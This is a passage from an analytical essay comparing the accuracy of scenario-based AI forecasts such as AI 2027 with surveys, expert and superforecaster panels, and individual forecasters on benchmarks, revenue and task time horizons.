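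Respondents with early timelines were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as the rest. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. That caveat is needed because respondents who expected it later were about as accurate.

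The survey also tested some of the people behind *AI 2027* on point forecasts. Of 413 ranked forecasters, Kokotajlo came 41st, his co-author Thomas Larsen 16th and their colleague Jonas Vollmer 10th. All three did well on Cybench and on public concern about AI, but Kokotajlo and Larsen were too optimistic about RE-Bench. The ranking covers only staff who agreed to be named, and Lifland stayed anonymous because he was helping to judge the outcomes. The results are still good, and they show that people who write scenarios can also be good at ordinary forecasting, but they don't show how much writing the scenario helped.

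### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger test between June and October 2022, about a year after Kokotajlo's essay. In it, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records on earlier questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of those the institute uses earned the title in the IARPA tournament that tested scenario training, and the rest on a public forecasting site.

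By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
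| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are poor forecasts, especially the superforecasters'. Giving 2.3% to an event that happens earns a Brier score of 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. But the four misses shouldn't count as independent failures, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

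Events led other forecasters to change their minds before an AI reached the gold-medal standard. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 15 people answering *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median date of November 2025. A group of 284 gave April 2026 for an open-source AI winning gold. Both questions set stricter conditions than the tournament's question, so the later dates don't necessarily mean that these people expected the first gold-standard result later than it happened.

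The tournament's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so their forecasts don't show that experts are always too cautious about technology. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, which was 60 times the actual amount, and the median superforecaster expected 32 times the actual amount. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

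Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about slow changes or rare events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on such questions. The result therefore doesn't establish that extending the trend would have predicted the AI milestones. But a scenario writer who beats a panel may have done so by following the trend, as Kokotajlo said he mostly did.

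His essay gave no figures for these four achievements, so nobody can compare the two directly. The closest comparison is that he correctly expected rapid progress in language models when most superforecasters didn't. His acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently expected it too. This suggests that people close to the subject had an advantage over good general forecasters, whichever method they used.

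### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

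The direction of the error is clear, but its size depends on very few problems. A reader commented on the article that the section had 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. When the institute asked the question, the best models had solved one problem each. Together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. The problems also change over time, and later sets may be harder.

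In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast is almost certainly too low unless progress nearly stops.

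Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the trend from 2019 to early 2025. If the panel had used the faster recent rate, doubling about every four months, it would have forecast around six and a half hours. So even without a scenario of what would happen next, extrapolating the recent trend would probably have beaten the panel.

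Superforecasters have changed their views on AI more than experts have since 2022. They used to expect less from AI than experts did, but in 2026 their median date for a system that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Over nine months, they also raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

The panel still expects highly capable AI much later than the scenario writers do. The median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The superforecasters' median is 2047. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and by August the AI Futures Project's forecasts had become slightly earlier.

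Part of that gap comes from different definitions. An automated coder has to replace a company's programmers, while the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, because AI Digest's respondents were forecasting an even more demanding target, which seems to include physical work, and their median was still 2030.

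### Forecasts that individuals put on record

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had forecast slower progress than occurred, took the AI Digest survey in December 2024 and came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where scores jumped a week after she answered. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, but the actual figure was roughly $30.5 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

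Cotra's new forecasts in January 2026 included a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be over 15 hours. The best published figure was then 4 hours and 49 minutes. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative and that her new guess was over 100 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. The *AI 2027* update for early 2026 also reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected.

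Her revenue forecast for December 2026, $110 billion for the same three companies, also looks too low. By the end of July, Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, and the lower of the recent figures for OpenAI is $40 billion. She forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167 in September, so this forecast was close with more than three months left.

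Cotra also named ten tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the status of these forecasts as follows.

| Subject | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not done |
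| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem of 2026: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

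Overall, she judged that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and organising and video roughly on schedule. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. The doubt about the mathematics paper was whether AI could explain its results well enough to write one alone. OpenAI has since published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which weakens that doubt, though OpenAI warns that some results could contain errors.

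Sceptics have had some clear successes. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this as correct. Brundage himself had warned that AI would probably become capable of causing a very serious incident in 2025, which she judged likely false. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false in her view. So was the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025.

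Amodei may have been wrong mainly about the date. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, eight months after his deadline. But this figure covers only one company, and an AI company is likely to adopt such tools before others do.

Predictions of what AI won't do have failed too. In 2023 Taylor expected that AI would still fail in 2025 at a type of word puzzle that is easy for humans, and she now says she underestimated the progress of language models. Whether other forecasts came true depends on how their terms are defined. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, they had reached eight-hour tasks at 50% success by February, but the figure published in May for 80% success was only about three hours.

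A better comparison for Kokotajlo's essay is the annual *State of AI Report*, which makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and later grades all of them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions as correct (48%) and another 13 as partly right. Its predictions from 2021 to 2023, which cover roughly the same period as the essay's graded chapters, did slightly better, with 14 of 27 correct (52%).

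Kokotajlo's hit rate for 2022 to 2024 was 54% by one count. He made all his predictions in August 2021, while the report's writers made new ones each year, using new information, and never had to look more than a year ahead. That makes his result more impressive than theirs, unless his predictions were easier. They may have been, since many of the report's predictions concerned particular takeovers or exact sums of money. The report's writers also grade themselves, so neither figure is precise enough to show who did better. Their most common mistake was to expect something too early. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but it had happened by 2022.

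### The same quantities, forecast both ways

Few quantities appear both in a step-by-step forecast and in a survey, panel or individual forecast. The table gives the closest matches.

| Quantity | Step-by-step forecast | Other forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | *AI 2027* (April 2025): 85% by mid-2025 | AI Digest respondents (from December 2024): 88% by the end of 2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025 and 80.9% by the end |
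| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* (April 2025): $18 billion for the leading company | AI Digest respondents (from December 2024): $16 billion for three companies | About $20 billion for the leader, $30.4 billion for the three |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Central path of the April 2025 model that fits the story: about three working weeks | Expert panel (April–May 2026): 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes, published in May 2026 |
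| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | *AI 2027* (April 2025): $55 billion for the leading company | Cotra (January 2026): $110 billion for three companies | Reportedly over $65 billion for Anthropic alone by the end of July |

On SWE-bench Verified, the survey did somewhat better than *AI 2027*. Its respondents had less recent information, but their forecast allowed more time, until the end of the year, and progress still fell short of it. OpenAI later found that about 16% of the problems had faulty tests, which may explain part of both misses.

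The starting score is also open to dispute. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* uses 65%, the best score it found for the time *AI 2027* was published, rather than the 72% its authors used. On that basis, models had made half of the predicted gain by mid-2025 instead of a fifth. Another outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, but it used OSWorld-Verified, a successor to the computer-use benchmark that *AI 2027* had named.

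*AI 2027* was clearly more accurate than the survey on 2025 revenue. Its figure was about 10% too low, and the survey's was 47% too low. The two forecasts were for different totals, though, and the survey's respondents had been given an outdated starting figure. For 2026, both forecasts in the table look too low.

The time horizon is the most revealing row because the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 35. AI Futures Project puts the horizon at three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at the end of 2026 on the path that leads to the story's superhuman coder in March 2027. To reach that from the figure published in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year. If it doubles every four months instead, it will end 2026 at about 12 hours, three and a half times the panel's forecast and a tenth of the story's. The panel also made its forecast a year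 after the story's, when accuracy should have been much easier.

Missing this figure would count more against the story's schedule than against the authors' own median forecasts, which are later. METR's current tasks may also be too short to measure the outcome reliably.

### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle the argument about takeoff

The result of a forecast can favour one view over another only if the two views predict different results. Suppose one person expects a takeoff in 2027 and forecasts a benchmark score of 85%, while another expects decades of ordinary progress and forecasts 80%. Both have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the score turns out to be 81%, that result is only about 1.08 times as likely on the second view as on the first. Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now give the second a probability of 52%.

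The main disagreement is about what happens after AI starts to do much of the research. According to Taylor, the economist and AI forecaster Matthew Barnett predicted in 2025 that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct "based on vibes until around 2029". Yet he didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. If he is right, reviewers could grade the scenario well for several more years before its main claim fails.

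The 2022 tournament gives some direct evidence on whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the risk of global catastrophe by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Readers therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the long-term estimates, and the result doesn't show whose estimates are right.

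Benchmarks also leave out much of what research requires. RE-Bench tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, while real AI research involves huge amounts of code and many tasks at once. A model can therefore beat the human reference solution on RE-Bench without being able to run a research programme.

Cotra applies the same caution to her own forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. In August she found that her smaller milestones were arriving early, but she didn't think this should automatically raise her estimates for the extreme ones. Measurements of R&D uplift would better separate the two sides, but the AI Digest survey for 2025 had no question about it.

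### No panel has a score for a whole sequence

Surveys and panels, like the collections of older forecasts, mostly test single steps. For a fair comparison with a step-by-step forecast, a panel would have to give a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had held.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three descriptions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. It asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match, which isn't the same as asking how likely each one is. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens would answer 25%, even if they don't think rapid progress has a 25% chance. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording of its results in *Introducing LEAP*.

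The other attempt is closer to forecasting a link. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasters' estimates of what would happen to the economy if AI progressed at a given pace. A grader can score these conditional forecasts only if AI does progress at that pace. A panel that forecast every link in *AI 2027* would have the same problem, because a grader could not score its estimates for later links once an earlier link failed. The grader could still score its estimates for the first links, and the panel could revise the rest as each date passed.
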